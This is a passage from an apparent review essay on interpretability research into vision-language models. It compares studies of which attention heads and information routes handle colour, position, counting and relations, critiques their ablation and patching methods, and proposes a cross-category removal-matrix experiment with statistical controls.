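| Natural | Recognition | 3.3 | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Natural | Localisation | 89.9 | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |
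| Natural | Relations | 91.4 | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |

According to the patching results, recognition uses the direct route and relations use the text-mediated one. Localisation is direct for drawings and text-mediated for natural images. The layer-by-layer results agree. Copying the question's states has no effect on recognition at any layer, while copying the image's states works even in late layers. For relations, the image's states stop mattering after the middle layers, by which point the information has moved to the question's words. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a similar first step, in which the model attaches an object's location to the word that names the object.

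The pattern holds in InternVL3.5 and in the Qwen3-VL models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, although the smaller Qwen model follows the question's words in only 79 per cent of the relation drawings. LLaVA-1.5, however, uses the text-mediated route for localisation in drawings as well.

### Blocking a route

Blocking the last token's access to the image has almost no effect on any task, even recognition, where patching indicates that the last token gets its information from the image. Salazar and colleagues conclude that the model uses the text-mediated route instead. To test whether that route could be enough, they replaced the image with random noise and copied in the question's states from a run with the real image. The model chose the correct answer for every drawing and for 82 to 96 per cent of the natural images, depending on the task. The question's states evidently contain the object's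 identity even when the model doesn't normally get it from them.

For relations, the fallback can also work in the other direction. With drawings, the model follows the question's words 98 per cent of the time, but blocking those words from the image lowers accuracy only from 100 to 89.5 per cent. Another route must therefore be able to carry most of the information.

This limits what knockouts alone can establish. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a model that also takes sound, *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) reports large drops on all tasks after cutting off the question's access to pictures and sound, and almost none after cutting off the last token's access. The paper takes this as confirmation that the information reaches the answer through the question. But Salazar and colleagues also found almost no effect at the last token in recognition, even though patching suggested that the information took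 the direct route.

The missing effect has another possible explanation that doesn't require any rerouting. Between the question and the last token, a prompt contains markers such as the tag that opens the assistant's reply. Salazar and colleagues left these markers out of both groups, so they neither patched nor blocked them. They suggest that when they block the question from the last token, image information may still reach that token through the markers. The same could happen when they block the image from the last token, and perhaps in the intact model too. Kim and colleagues' results for LLaVA-1.5 make this plausible, since pieces of the word "ASSISTANT" were among the few positions that mattered for naming an object.

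LLaVA's results on recognition are harder to explain. Blocking the question's words from the image lowers its accuracy on the drawings from 100 to 24.5 per cent, the same as its score without an image, while blocking the last token from the image lowers it by only half a point. This suggests a route through the text, although Salazar and colleagues' patching results indicate a direct one. The question's words may need some information from the image before later positions can use the rest, or the blocking may disrupt the states at those words so much that the model can no longer follow the question. The evidence for a direct route in recognition is therefore stronger for Qwen than for LLaVA.

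### Does the route depend on meaning?

The route can change even when the subject matter stays the same. In the standard recognition prompt, Salazar and colleagues ask for the object's shape in a single word. When they list the permitted answers instead, recognition shifts towards the text-mediated route, although the drawings are the same and accuracy stays at 100 per cent. Rewording the question without changing the form of the answer does not cause this shift. Across four wordings, the model follows the question's words in 86.5 to 98 per cent of relation drawings and in none of the localisation drawings.

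The model also uses different routes to locate objects in drawings and in natural images. Salazar and colleagues suggest this is because photographs contain other objects, so the model first has to find the one in question. The result for the relation drawings is consistent with this explanation, since they contain two shapes and the model uses the text-mediated route for them.

The recognition task for photographs is further evidence that relations don't have a route of their own, though the researchers don't discuss it. Most of its questions are "What is the person holding?" V-SEAM would treat holding as a relation (one of its examples is whether a woman is holding skis), but the model answers these questions by the direct route. If relations had their own route, we would expect the model to use it both for these questions and for "Where is the dog in relation to the cat?" The test has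 only 61 pairs of pictures, but the larger Qwen models give the same result.

A model may also use both routes to answer a single question. In Gandikota and colleagues' task, the panel's location travels through the word for the shape, and gaze heads then use that location to read the letter from the image. Tracing the route of each piece of information may therefore be more useful than assigning each question a single route.

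*How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) found little variation between six tasks in LLaVA-1.5-7B. It estimates, layer by layer, how much information about the answer comes only from the visual input and how much comes only from the language input. In all six tasks, the visual part shrinks and the language part grows sharply in the late layers, and the turning points are at similar depths. This measure is broad and could miss differences in route between tasks, but it gives no sign that each task has its own route.

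These results don't show whether colour and position use different heads. Information about two categories could pass from the image to the question and then to the last token through entirely separate heads, and Salazar and colleagues would still record one route. They leave identifying the heads behind each route to future work.

### How Qwen2.5-VL counts dots

*Counting Circuits* first looks for the token positions that matter, then for the heads. The researchers showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B pairs of pictures with different numbers of black dots on a white background and asked how many there were. They copied states from one run into the other and recorded how often the answer changed to the other picture's count. In the first 15 layers, copying the image's states changed it reliably. From layer 15 onwards, the effect of copying these states fell sharply, while the effect of copying the last prompt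 token's state rose, peaking at layer 23. Copying the states of the question's words had little effect, so counting dots seems to take what Salazar and colleagues would call the direct route. The correct number first appears among the logit lens's top ten words between layers 19 and 26, and reaches first place in the last two layers.

To find the heads involved, the researchers patched each head separately on 100 pairs and measured how much the answer's logit changed relative to the alternative's. They counted a head as important if the change exceeded 0.05, and 43 of the model's 784 heads met this threshold.

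They then described what each head writes with HeadLens, a version of the logit lens with a learned correction for how each layer encodes words:

$$\ell_h = U\,\operatorname{norm}\!\left(A\,W_O^{h} z_h + b\right)$$

Here z_h is the head's output, W_O^h is the head's part of the output matrix, and U turns the result into scores for words. The researchers train the correction, A and b, once per layer, so that the combined output of the layer's heads predicts the model's final answer. They then apply the same correction to one head at a time. An older method, AttentionLens, trains a separate correction for every head, which makes most heads in the second half of the network look as if they predict the answer.

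The next table shows some of the important heads. The last column shows how often HeadLens's top word for each head is the correct count.

| Head | Importance | Attention on the image | Top word correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| L26H26 | 0.80 | 3% | 55% |
| L26H24 | 0.79 | 30% | 53% |
| L26H25 | 0.72 | 31% | 77% |
| L18H10 | 0.52 | 94% | 3% |
| L16H1 | 0.39 | 90% | 0% |
| L22H13 | 0.29 | 54% | 48% |
| L19H23 | 0.15 | 54% | 14% |

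The researchers divide the heads into routing heads, which attend mainly to the image and bring information about it into the text, and aggregation heads, which attend mainly to the text and produce the number. L18H10 and L26H26 fit these descriptions well, but the groups overlap. A head counts as routing if more than half of its attention is on the image, and as aggregation if its top word is correct more than 10 per cent of the time. L22H13 meets both cut-offs, and so does L19H23, which the researchers use as their example of a routing head.

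The evidence for two other groups of heads is weaker. "Visual grounding heads", mostly in layer 1, write words for colours and shapes, but the 20 most important heads are all in layer 16 or later. The researchers also describe L26H8 as a detector of whether any object is present, because HeadLens reads "1" from it whenever the picture contains an object. But all their dot pictures contain between one and ten dots, so a head that always wrote "1" would look the same. HeadLens could also read "1" from a head that writes almost nothing, because only b would be left and the normalisation would scale it up to full size. The researchers trained the correction on counting pictures, so b may well favour a number.

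LLaVA-1.5-7B shows a weaker version of the pattern. The image's states lose their influence in the later layers, but the last token of the prompt doesn't take over. HeadLens finds faint traces of numbers scattered over layers 14 to 31. Even in the best layer, the correct number is among the top ten words 1.6 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent in Qwen. The researchers suggest that training left LLaVA's counting circuit underdeveloped. The model gives the right number of dots in 24 per cent of cases, compared with 76 per cent for Qwen, so there may be little successful counting to trace.

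### Is it a circuit?

The position results show that information moves from the image to the last token, and the important heads are in the right layers to move it. But *Counting Circuits* doesn't test whether L26H26 depends on L18H10's output. The researchers call finding complete end-to-end circuits intractable in models of this size, partly because of backup heads, and focus on the most important heads. They identify heads with plausible roles and a route between positions, but the links between the heads are inferred from their depth and from where they attend.

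*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces links between features rather than between attention heads. It replaces the feed-forward blocks with more interpretable approximations, called transcoders, and graphs how their features influence one another in tasks such as recognising objects and counting. The paper reports that this takes a lot of manual work, which makes the circuits difficult to evaluate quantitatively. Comparing the graphs for hundreds of colour and position questions would be harder still.

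*Counting Circuits* also tests whether other tasks use the same heads as counting. For each task, the researchers replaced each head's output with its average, one head at a time, and listed the 20 heads whose replacement lowered the answer's logit most. Counting shares more than a third of its 20 heads (at least seven) with tasks that require more reasoning, whereas two random lists would share about 0.5 heads on average. Colour questions share very few heads with any other task. The researchers conclude that colour depends on perception alone, while counting uses a more general reasoning circuit. However, the tasks differ in their pictures, wording and answers, and the researchers didn't test colour questions with the counting heads removed, or counting with the colour heads removed.

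Their other evidence for a shared circuit comes from training. Qwen2.5-VL improved by 1.54 points on average across three general benchmarks after training on 8,000 pictures of dots and polygons, but lost 0.3 points after training on colours and shapes. About 1.0 of the 1.54 points came from ordinary fine-tuning, which did not target the heads they had found. The colour and shape training also used fewer pictures and changed different parts of the model. The comparison suggests that practice at counting helps with other tasks, but it gives little evidence of which heads are responsible.

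### One task in words and in pictures

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) show in *Same Task, Different Circuits* that different heads can matter for two kinds of question even when the model does the same thing in both cases. They gave three models (Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B) five tasks, each in two versions. In the counting task, for example, the model sees either a picture of some objects or a list of their names, and has to say how many are bananas. The other tasks are arithmetic, naming the colour of an object from its place in a row, recalling facts about a person or landmark, and judging the mood of a scene.

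In this study, a circuit is a set of attention heads and neurons, each at a particular position in the prompt. The researchers scored these components with a fast approximation to patching, then took the smallest set of top scorers that kept faithfulness above 80 per cent. They measured faithfulness on prompts they hadn't used for scoring, replacing all activations outside the set with those from a prompt with a different answer. This standard is stricter than the one for V-SEAM's lists, because the set has to reproduce most of the model's performance without the rest of the model. The circuits contain on average 7 per cent of components for text and 15 per cent for pictures.

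The two versions of a task share only 18 per cent of their components on average, after a correction for chance. The overlap is close to zero where the model processes the picture or the list. It is 12 per cent at the words of the question, which are nearly identical in both versions, and 38 per cent at the last token.

Nikankin and colleagues then swapped the components that the picture and text circuits use at the question's words, and the circuits remained almost as faithful as before. Swapping the components used at the last token had the same result, but swapping those that process the picture or the list was no better than using random ones. The two versions therefore use largely different components to perform much the same function at the question and the last token.

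The overlap figures probably exaggerate how separate the components are, because the measure divides the number of shared components by the number that appear in at least one of the two circuits. In Gemma's counting task, the text circuit contains 5 per cent of components and the picture circuit 20 per cent. If the same proportions held at the question's words and the smaller set lay entirely inside the larger one, the corrected overlap would be only about 22 per cent. Such nesting would also partly explain why the exchanges succeeded. Nikankin and colleagues don't compare circuits from two halves of the same prompts, so some of the difference could be noise.

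Even so, the result weakens any argument that non-overlapping lists of heads show different kinds of processing. V-SEAM's colour and spatial lists for LLaVA share no heads, but Nikankin and colleagues found nearly as little overlap at the words of a question when the task and the answer's subject stayed the same. Swapping heads between the colour and spatial categories would be more informative than counting the heads they share.

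The study also found that the states at image positions come to resemble those of the corresponding words only in later layers, after subsequent positions in the sequence have already read from them. When the researchers copied these later states back into earlier layers, accuracy on pictures rose by 4.6 points on average, closing about a third of the accuracy gap between the picture and text versions. They tried many pairs of layers and reported the best for each task, so the true benefit may be smaller.

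### Changing only the subject

Salazar and colleagues keep the shapes and colours the same across their drawings and change the task, while Nikankin and colleagues change the form of the input. Neither study compares two kinds of content within one task.

*Counting Circuits* includes two datasets that could help test whether models use separate heads for different kinds of meaning. One is a test set of realistic pictures of cats, dogs, birds, cars, fish and people, with the same question about each. The researchers could have ranked the heads separately for counting cats and counting cars, but they used the set only to measure accuracy. The other dataset shows a single coloured shape and asks either "What is the color of the star in the image?" or "What is the shape of the red object in the image?" The pictures are the same and the questions are closely matched, which avoids most of the problems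 with wording in V-SEAM. The researchers used this dataset to train the model and didn't trace separate routes for colour and shape.

Of these studies, only the one by Gandikota and colleagues both tests links between heads and varies the kind of content. In that study, the route starts with the same binding heads for colour and shape.

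## Comparing the studies, and what adequate evidence would look like

The table compares the main studies. "Separate data" means the researchers chose heads on one set of examples and tested them on another. "Cross-removal" means they removed the heads chosen for one category, function or task and tested the model on a different one. A dash marks a cell left open.

| Study | Models | What varied | Basis for choosing heads | Random control | Separate data | Cross-removal | Routes traced |
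|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP | Category, with wording | Harm from removing one head | Ten heads, not matched by layer | Partly, for rescaling | No | No |
| Basile and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT, Gemma3, Qwen2.5-VL | Image task, caption topic | Match between output and a word list | Ten sets, matched by layer | Stated for a text task | Yes, in one model | No |
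| Kim and colleagues | Ten models, four families | Object in the picture | Regression over group removals | Random ranking | No, same pictures | No | Between positions |
| Jiang and colleagues | InternVL3, Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma | Cognitive function | Probe accuracy | Equal number of heads | Probes only | Yes | No |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, LLaVA-OneVision | Kind of input | Attention to the relevant region | Yes | – | No | No |
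| Gandikota and Bau | Qwen3-VL, LLaVA | Panel or object | Attention to the named panel | Heads from similar layers | Comics, then photographs | No | No |
| Gandikota and colleagues | Qwen3-VL | Colour or shape as the cue | Mostly patching | Yes | – | By patching, for shape and answer language | Between heads |
| Salazar and colleagues | Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, LLaVA-1.5 | Task | No heads chosen | – | – | – | Between positions |
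| *Counting Circuits* | Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.5 | Task | Patching or removing one head | – | – | No | Between positions |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Qwen2-VL, Pixtral, Gemma-3 | Picture or text version | Approximate patching | Random components | Yes | Swapped components | No |

None of these studies varies the category of meaning while keeping the wording and answer format fixed, and also removes each category's heads and tests the model on the other categories. Basile and colleagues come closest, but each of their tasks uses a different vocabulary for its answers.

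Jiang and colleagues trained their probes on 4,604 subquestions and held back 1,141 for testing. But they seem to have used the held-back questions both to rank the heads by accuracy and to test the effect of masking them, so the ranking had already drawn on the test data. The two benchmarks they used as a further check, OK-VQA and Clevr-Math, had also supplied questions for CogVision. Good results there would show that the heads matter for other questions from the same sources, but not that the findings transfer to new material.

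### Why the studies disagree

Wang and colleagues remove ten colour heads from LLaVA-1.5, and its accuracy falls by under 2 points. Basile and colleagues invert 16 heads in LLaVA-NeXT, and its accuracy on digits falls by about three quarters. But inverting a head is a harsher intervention than V-SEAM's averaging, and guessing succeeds far more often on yes-or-no questions than on digits. The two results are therefore weak evidence about whether digits depend on fewer heads than colours do.

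How researchers choose heads affects the results even when everything else stays the same. Basile and colleagues repeated their classification experiment with the same model, pictures and inversion, but chose the heads with the logit lens. The table gives accuracy as a fraction of the intact model's.

| Task | 16 heads, matching pursuit | 16 heads, logit lens | 32 heads, matching pursuit | 32 heads, logit lens |
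|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| EuroSAT (satellite) | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| RESISC45 (aerial) | 0.82 | 1.03 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| DTD (textures) | 0.94 | 1.04 | 0.58 | 1.02 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

For digits, the logit lens and matching pursuit agree once the group of heads is large enough. For textures, intervening on 32 heads chosen by matching pursuit removes two fifths of the accuracy, while intervening on 32 chosen by the logit lens has no effect. A researcher who used only the logit lens might conclude that the model spreads the computation widely, when the search may have missed the important heads.

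Kim and colleagues reject V-SEAM's method of ranking heads one at a time, because other heads can make up for the loss of one. If they are right about LLaVA, V-SEAM's lists for that model leave out heads that have substitutes. InstructBLIP may have fewer substitutes for its relation heads, since removing ten of them did so much damage.

Studies disagree about shared heads partly because they measure different things. Attention scores select heads by where they read, which favours general-purpose heads, while output-based scores select them by what they write, which favours specialised ones. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) criticises earlier work on localization heads for examining only the shape of the attention maps, without establishing that the model needs those heads. It proposes a small set of "visual retrieval heads" that it describes as causal, universal and sparse. Showing that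 these heads are universal across kinds of meaning would require evidence that removing them harms questions about colour, position and objects to a similar degree.

### Questions that differ only in category

An adequate test starts with questions whose words don't reveal the category being tested. One way is to ask "Which description fits the picture, A or B?" every time, with options that differ only in that category. For a colour question, the options could be "a blue cup left of a plate" and "a green cup left of a plate". For a position question, they could be "a blue cup left of a plate" and "a blue cup right of a plate". Both questions contain colour words and position words, and the answer to both is a letter. Heads that respond to the word "left", or that help to write "blue", should then matter no more for one category than for the other.

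The researcher would use the same pictures for both categories and choose items that the intact model gets right about equally often. A second version with yes-or-no answers would show whether the result depends on answering with letters.

Next, the researcher divides the pictures into two halves, chooses heads on one half and tests them on the other. All questions about a picture have to stay in the same half because they aren't independent. Choosing and testing heads on the same questions can produce a false effect. If no head mattered and the scores of 1,024 heads were just noise, the ten highest scores would still average about 2.7 standard deviations above zero, and a test on the same questions would reproduce some of that apparent importance.

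The heads should be scored and removed in groups, so that heads within a group can't compensate for each other's removal. Groups of 10, 30 and 100 heads would show how the damage grows. For each group, the researcher should also remove random sets with the same number of heads in each layer and outputs of similar size. Head Pursuit used ten random sets, which is too few for a strict test, because an eleventh random set would do more damage than the other ten about 9 per cent of the time. With 99 random sets for comparison, that chance falls to 1 per cent.

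Disabling random heads shows how much harm the loss of an arbitrary group does, but the claim is about differences between categories. As a more direct control, the researcher mixes the colour and position questions, divides them at random into two mock categories and repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of heads. Any selectivity that appears for the mock categories comes from noise.

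### The removal matrix

The results fill a matrix. Let a_j be accuracy on category j. The entry for heads chosen for category i and tested on category j is

$$D_{ij} = a_j(\text{random heads removed}) - a_j(\text{heads for } i \text{ removed})$$

where the first term averages over the matched random sets. A positive entry means that the chosen heads do more harm than random ones. For two categories A and B, the interaction adds the drops each group causes in its own category and subtracts the drops it causes in the other:

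$$I = D_{AA} + D_{BB} - D_{AB} - D_{BA}$$

The next table holds two invented matrices, in percentage points.

| Heads removed | Specialised model: colour | Specialised model: position | Shared model: colour | Shared model: position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour heads | 20 | 4 | 20 | 19 |
| Position heads | 5 | 24 | 21 | 22 |

For the specialised model, I = 20 + 24 − 4 − 5 = 35. For the shared model, I = 20 + 22 − 19 − 21 = 2. Wang and colleagues publish only the drops within each category, which are almost the same in the two models (20 and 24 against 20 and 22), so their results can't distinguish these models.

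Whether an interaction of 2 points can be distinguished from zero depends on the number of test questions. Suppose each category has 1,000 questions, and removing a group of heads turns 240 right answers wrong and 40 wrong answers right. The drop is 20 points, with a standard error of about 1.5. Combining four such entries gives an interaction with a standard error of about 3 points if their errors are independent. The shared model's 2 points would then be within the noise, while 35 would be far outside it. Repeating the division of the pictures would also account for the uncertainty from choosing the heads.

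This experiment is feasible. With seven categories, 1,000 questions in each, three group sizes and three ways of removing heads, the matrix requires 441,000 runs of the model. Kim and colleagues ran LLaVA-1.5-7B about 2 million times in roughly 160 GPU hours, so at the same speed the matrix would take about 35 GPU hours. Adding 99 random sets of heads for each category, at one group size and with one way of removing them, would take about 390 more.

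### When a positive interaction misleads

A large interaction doesn't guarantee that each category has heads of its own. *Cognitive Mirrors*, the study of text models by Ma and colleagues, reports enough figures to calculate it for retrieval and recall. Measured against random masking, the interaction is 62 points in Llama3.1-8B and 60 in Qwen3-8B. The two models nevertheless behave quite differently:

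| Heads masked | Llama: retrieval | Llama: recall | Qwen3: retrieval | Qwen3: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval heads | 76.5 | 50.5 | 37.1 | −4.1 |
| Recall heads | 9.4 | 45.4 | 4.1 | 23.2 |

Both models show a double dissociation in the usual sense. But each row compares drops on two different tests, and one test may be easier to disrupt. Each column compares two groups of heads on the same test. Qwen3 passes that comparison too, but in Llama, disabling the retrieval heads harms recall more than disabling the recall heads does. A strong claim of specialisation should be supported by both comparisons.

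The interaction can also be positive when one category has no heads of its own. In Head Pursuit, with 16 heads inverted, the interaction for textures and satellite pictures is 0.22 of intact accuracy, even though inverting the satellite heads harms textures more than inverting the texture heads does. For MNIST digits and satellite pictures it is 0.98, and each category is harmed more by inverting its own heads than by inverting the other's.

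Near-perfect accuracy distorts the result in another way. Suppose a model gets 76 per cent of colour questions and 97 per cent of animal questions right, and two groups of heads are both general-purpose. Removing the first lowers the log-odds of a right answer, ln(p / (1 − p)), by 1.0 in both categories. Removing the second lowers them by 0.3 in both. If the first group happens to be called the colour heads and the second the animal heads, accuracy falls by these amounts:

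| Heads removed | Colour (76% intact) | Animals (97% intact) |
|---|---|---|
| "Colour heads" | 22.2 | 4.8 |
| "Animal heads" | 5.9 | 1.0 |

The interaction is 22.2 + 1.0 − 4.8 − 5.9 = 12.5 points, although neither group is specialised for either category. In log-odds it is 1.0 + 0.3 − 1.0 − 0.3 = 0. If the stronger group were called the animal heads instead, the interaction would be −12.5 points. This case fails the comparisons along rows and columns, because the "animal heads" affect performance on colour more than on animals, and affect performance on animals less than the "colour heads" do.

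V-SEAM's results look different in percentage points and in log-odds. Removing LLaVA's colour heads lowers accuracy on colour questions by 1.7 points, and removing its animal heads lowers accuracy on animal questions by 1.1 points. In log-odds, however, the drop for animals is about three times as large as the drop for colour (0.29 against 0.09). It is also slightly larger than the log-odds drop for spatial questions, where accuracy falls by 4.7 points. The animal figure is imprecise because so few answers changed, but ranking the three categories by points alone would put them in the wrong order.

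Harder animal questions would solve most of this problem. The researcher should also record the logit margin between the right and wrong answers for every question. If an interaction appears in accuracy but not in the margins, the accuracy scale is the likely cause.

### What double dissociation can establish

The argument from double dissociation comes from neuropsychology, which studies the mind through the effects of brain damage. Some patients can read irregular words such as "yacht" but not invented words such as "blick", and others show the reverse. Many researchers concluded from the two patterns that reading uses at least two processes that damage can affect separately, and some also inferred separate modules, each dedicated to one function.

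*Double Dissociation without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) challenged the last step. Plaut damaged different sets of connections in an artificial network that pronounced written words by way of their meanings. Damage to the connections leading from spelling to meaning harmed abstract words more than concrete ones. Severe damage to a "clean-up" circuit, which pulls an imprecise pattern towards the nearest known meaning, harmed concrete words more. Every word used both sets of connections, but concrete words had richer meanings in this network and so relied more on clean-up. The network therefore showed a double dissociation between abstract and concrete words without having a module for either.

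Plaut also compared many separate lesions of the same size in the same place. Their effects varied, so a striking single case could misrepresent what that kind of damage usually does. This matters in a field that often depends on individual patients.

Bullinaria and Chater (1995), in *Connectionist Modelling*, defended a more limited form of the inference. They trained small networks to perform two tasks and then damaged them. When single units had a large influence, double dissociations could appear by chance, because losing one unit might impair one task and losing another unit might impair the other. In networks that spread the work over more units, these accidents averaged out and left only a single dissociation, in which the same task was always impaired more. On their account, a double dissociation in a large network is evidence of some real separation, unless it is an accident of a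 few influential units.

The two positions are closer than they look. Damage showed that parts of Plaut's network worked differently, but it would have been wrong to call one part the module for abstract words. Researchers could make the same mistake with a vision-language model. Some heads might recover fine detail from small regions while others compare two regions. If the colour questions are about small objects, removing the first group will mainly harm answers about colour and removing the second will mainly harm answers about position, even though no head is dedicated to either. Matching the size of the objects across the two sets of questions would weaken the first effect. Asking the model to compare two colours with the second group removed would show whether those heads are needed for comparison in general.

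Other objections are much weaker here, because researchers can damage a network as often as they like and restore it each time. They don't have to wait for a rare patient or generalise from one lesion. In a model with 1,024 heads, they can remove each head on its own and, with more computation, each of the 523,776 pairs. They can't test every set of ten, since there are more than 10²³, but they can sample thousands and report the whole distribution of results.

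That freedom creates a risk, because a researcher who searches for the heads that seem to affect colour most will always find some. The study therefore needs a separate test set and mock categories. Studies of patients have no exact counterpart to these checks, since nobody chooses the patients' injuries. Bullinaria and Chater's warning about influential units also applies. If a result for ten heads comes from one of them, the researcher should repeat the test without that head.

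### Keeping heads, and cutting links

A sufficiency test keeps a group of heads and neutralises the others. It might separate two categories that removing heads can't, given the gap Kim and colleagues found between faithfulness and completeness.

The researcher can fill a second matrix in the same way, keeping only the colour heads or only the position heads and testing both categories. With only the colour heads, the model may fail both tests if it also needs shared heads to find the cup. It would therefore be better to keep a fixed set of shared heads throughout, chosen without using the final test, and add each category's heads in turn. If adding the colour heads restores colour answers but leaves position near 50 per cent, and adding the position heads does the reverse, the added heads supply something specific to their category.

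None of this establishes a literal pathway. A researcher needs to show one by path patching in both directions between groups of heads in different layers, as Gandikota and colleagues did with binding heads and relay heads.

Showing that a route is category-specific also requires a cross-test, in which the researcher cuts the colour link and asks the model about position, then cuts the position link and asks about colour. If both links pass through the same early heads and separate only in the last few layers, it would be more accurate to describe them as a shared route with specialised endings than as two pathways.

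### Does the result survive another method?

Any method of removing a head can influence the result. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared ways of altering the input and scoring the outcome when patching text models. They found that adding noise to the input and replacing its words could lead to different conclusions about which components matter. They preferred replacing words because noise can push the network outside its normal range. They also preferred logit differences to probabilities, partly because probabilities can miss components that work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues cite this work as a reason for editing their images instead of adding noise, but they then score individual heads using ablation and probability.

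Li and Janson (2024) address the replacement itself in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability*. A bad replacement can harm the model in two ways. It deletes the information that the component carried, and it may also give later layers a misleading signal. To reduce the second kind of harm, they replace the component's output with the constant vector that keeps the average loss as low as possible:

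$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}\left[\text{loss}(\text{model with the output fixed at } a)\right]$$

This constant is chosen to do the least damage on the data used to find it, so neither zero nor the mean can do less damage on that data. If replacing the colour heads' outputs with it still harms performance on colour questions, the model needed something in those outputs that varied from one input to the next. For the removal matrix, the researcher should find the constant using questions from all categories together, because a constant fitted only to colour questions would protect performance on colour and could hide the effect being tested.

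The language recall results in CogVision show that the choice of replacement for a head's output can change accuracy greatly, so the exact size of a drop means little. To support a finding of specialisation, the effects should have the same sign and the same pattern across rows and columns under mean, resample and optimal ablation.

Even a stable ablation result doesn't show that the chosen heads are the only correct answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) studied networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough to search exhaustively. Many different circuits reproduced the behaviour of one network, and a single circuit could support several interpretations. The usual criteria weren't enough to single out one explanation. A large vision-language model has many more possible circuits, so two teams could publish different lists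 of colour heads that both pass a sufficiency test.

A later paper led by Méloux, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), treats a discovered circuit as an estimate with a margin of error. It repeatedly applies a popular method for finding circuits in text models, varying the sample of prompts, their wording and the method's settings. The resulting circuits often differed considerably. The paper recommends that researchers report how stable a circuit is.

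This makes the published lists less important, and the removal matrix more important, for deciding whether models use separate heads. Suppose ten samples of colour questions give ten lists that share only half their heads. If removing the heads on any one list makes the model worse at colour questions but not at position questions, the model has a larger pool of colour heads, and each list is a sample from it. If the effects differ from list to list, the division between heads depends on the sample of questions. A researcher can distinguish these cases by adding each new list of colour heads to the matrix as another row.

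Training is another source of variation. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed several tasks through the training of text models of different sizes. They found that different heads could take over a role as training continued, while the overall procedure stayed much the same. Researchers therefore can't compare two training runs by head number. They should instead test whether each model has a group of heads that, when disabled, harms performance on colour but not on position.

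Replication is feasible for the smaller models. Liu and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5 trains in about a day on eight A100 GPUs. New runs that start from the same language model would test only what training on images adds, because most heads would begin with the same weights. To find out whether specialisation is a general result of training, researchers would also need language models trained separately from scratch.

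### Results that would favour diffuse computation

The test is useful only if it could also come out against specialisation. The three accounts predict different results:

| Measurement | Specialised heads | A few shared heads | Diffuse computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen heads compared with matched random heads | Much more harm, mainly in their own category | Much more harm in every category | Barely more harm at any group size |
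| Interaction compared with mock categories | Far larger | About the same | About the same |
| Accuracy when only a few dozen heads remain | Holds up mainly in the category they serve | Holds up in every category | Falls towards guessing |
| Effect of removing more heads | Steep fall in one category | Steep fall in all | Gradual fall in all |

A small interaction alone would not favour diffuse computation, because shared heads predict the same thing. The comparison with random heads separates the two.

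If researchers mask too few heads, other heads can substitute for them and make the computation look diffuse when it isn't, so researchers need to test larger groups before concluding that it is. But Jiang and colleagues found that while randomly masking up to 10 per cent of the heads in Qwen2.5-VL-3B had little effect, masking more than 25 per cent caused a sharp decline. Above 25 per cent, almost any group would look important for every category. In a model with 1,024 heads and a similar tolerance, tests would be informative for groups of up to one or two hundred heads. If masking the best groups of that size, chosen by more than one method, did hardly more harm than masking random groups, that would be strong evidence that the computation is diffuse.

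The researcher should also check that the procedure can detect a division where one exists. Qwen3-VL-8B is a suitable test case because Gandikota and colleagues found that one set of its heads carries a shape's identity and another determines the language of the answer. The same scoring, group sizes and ablations should separate those two functions. If they don't, the researcher couldn't infer anything about how that model handles colour and position from a failure to separate them.
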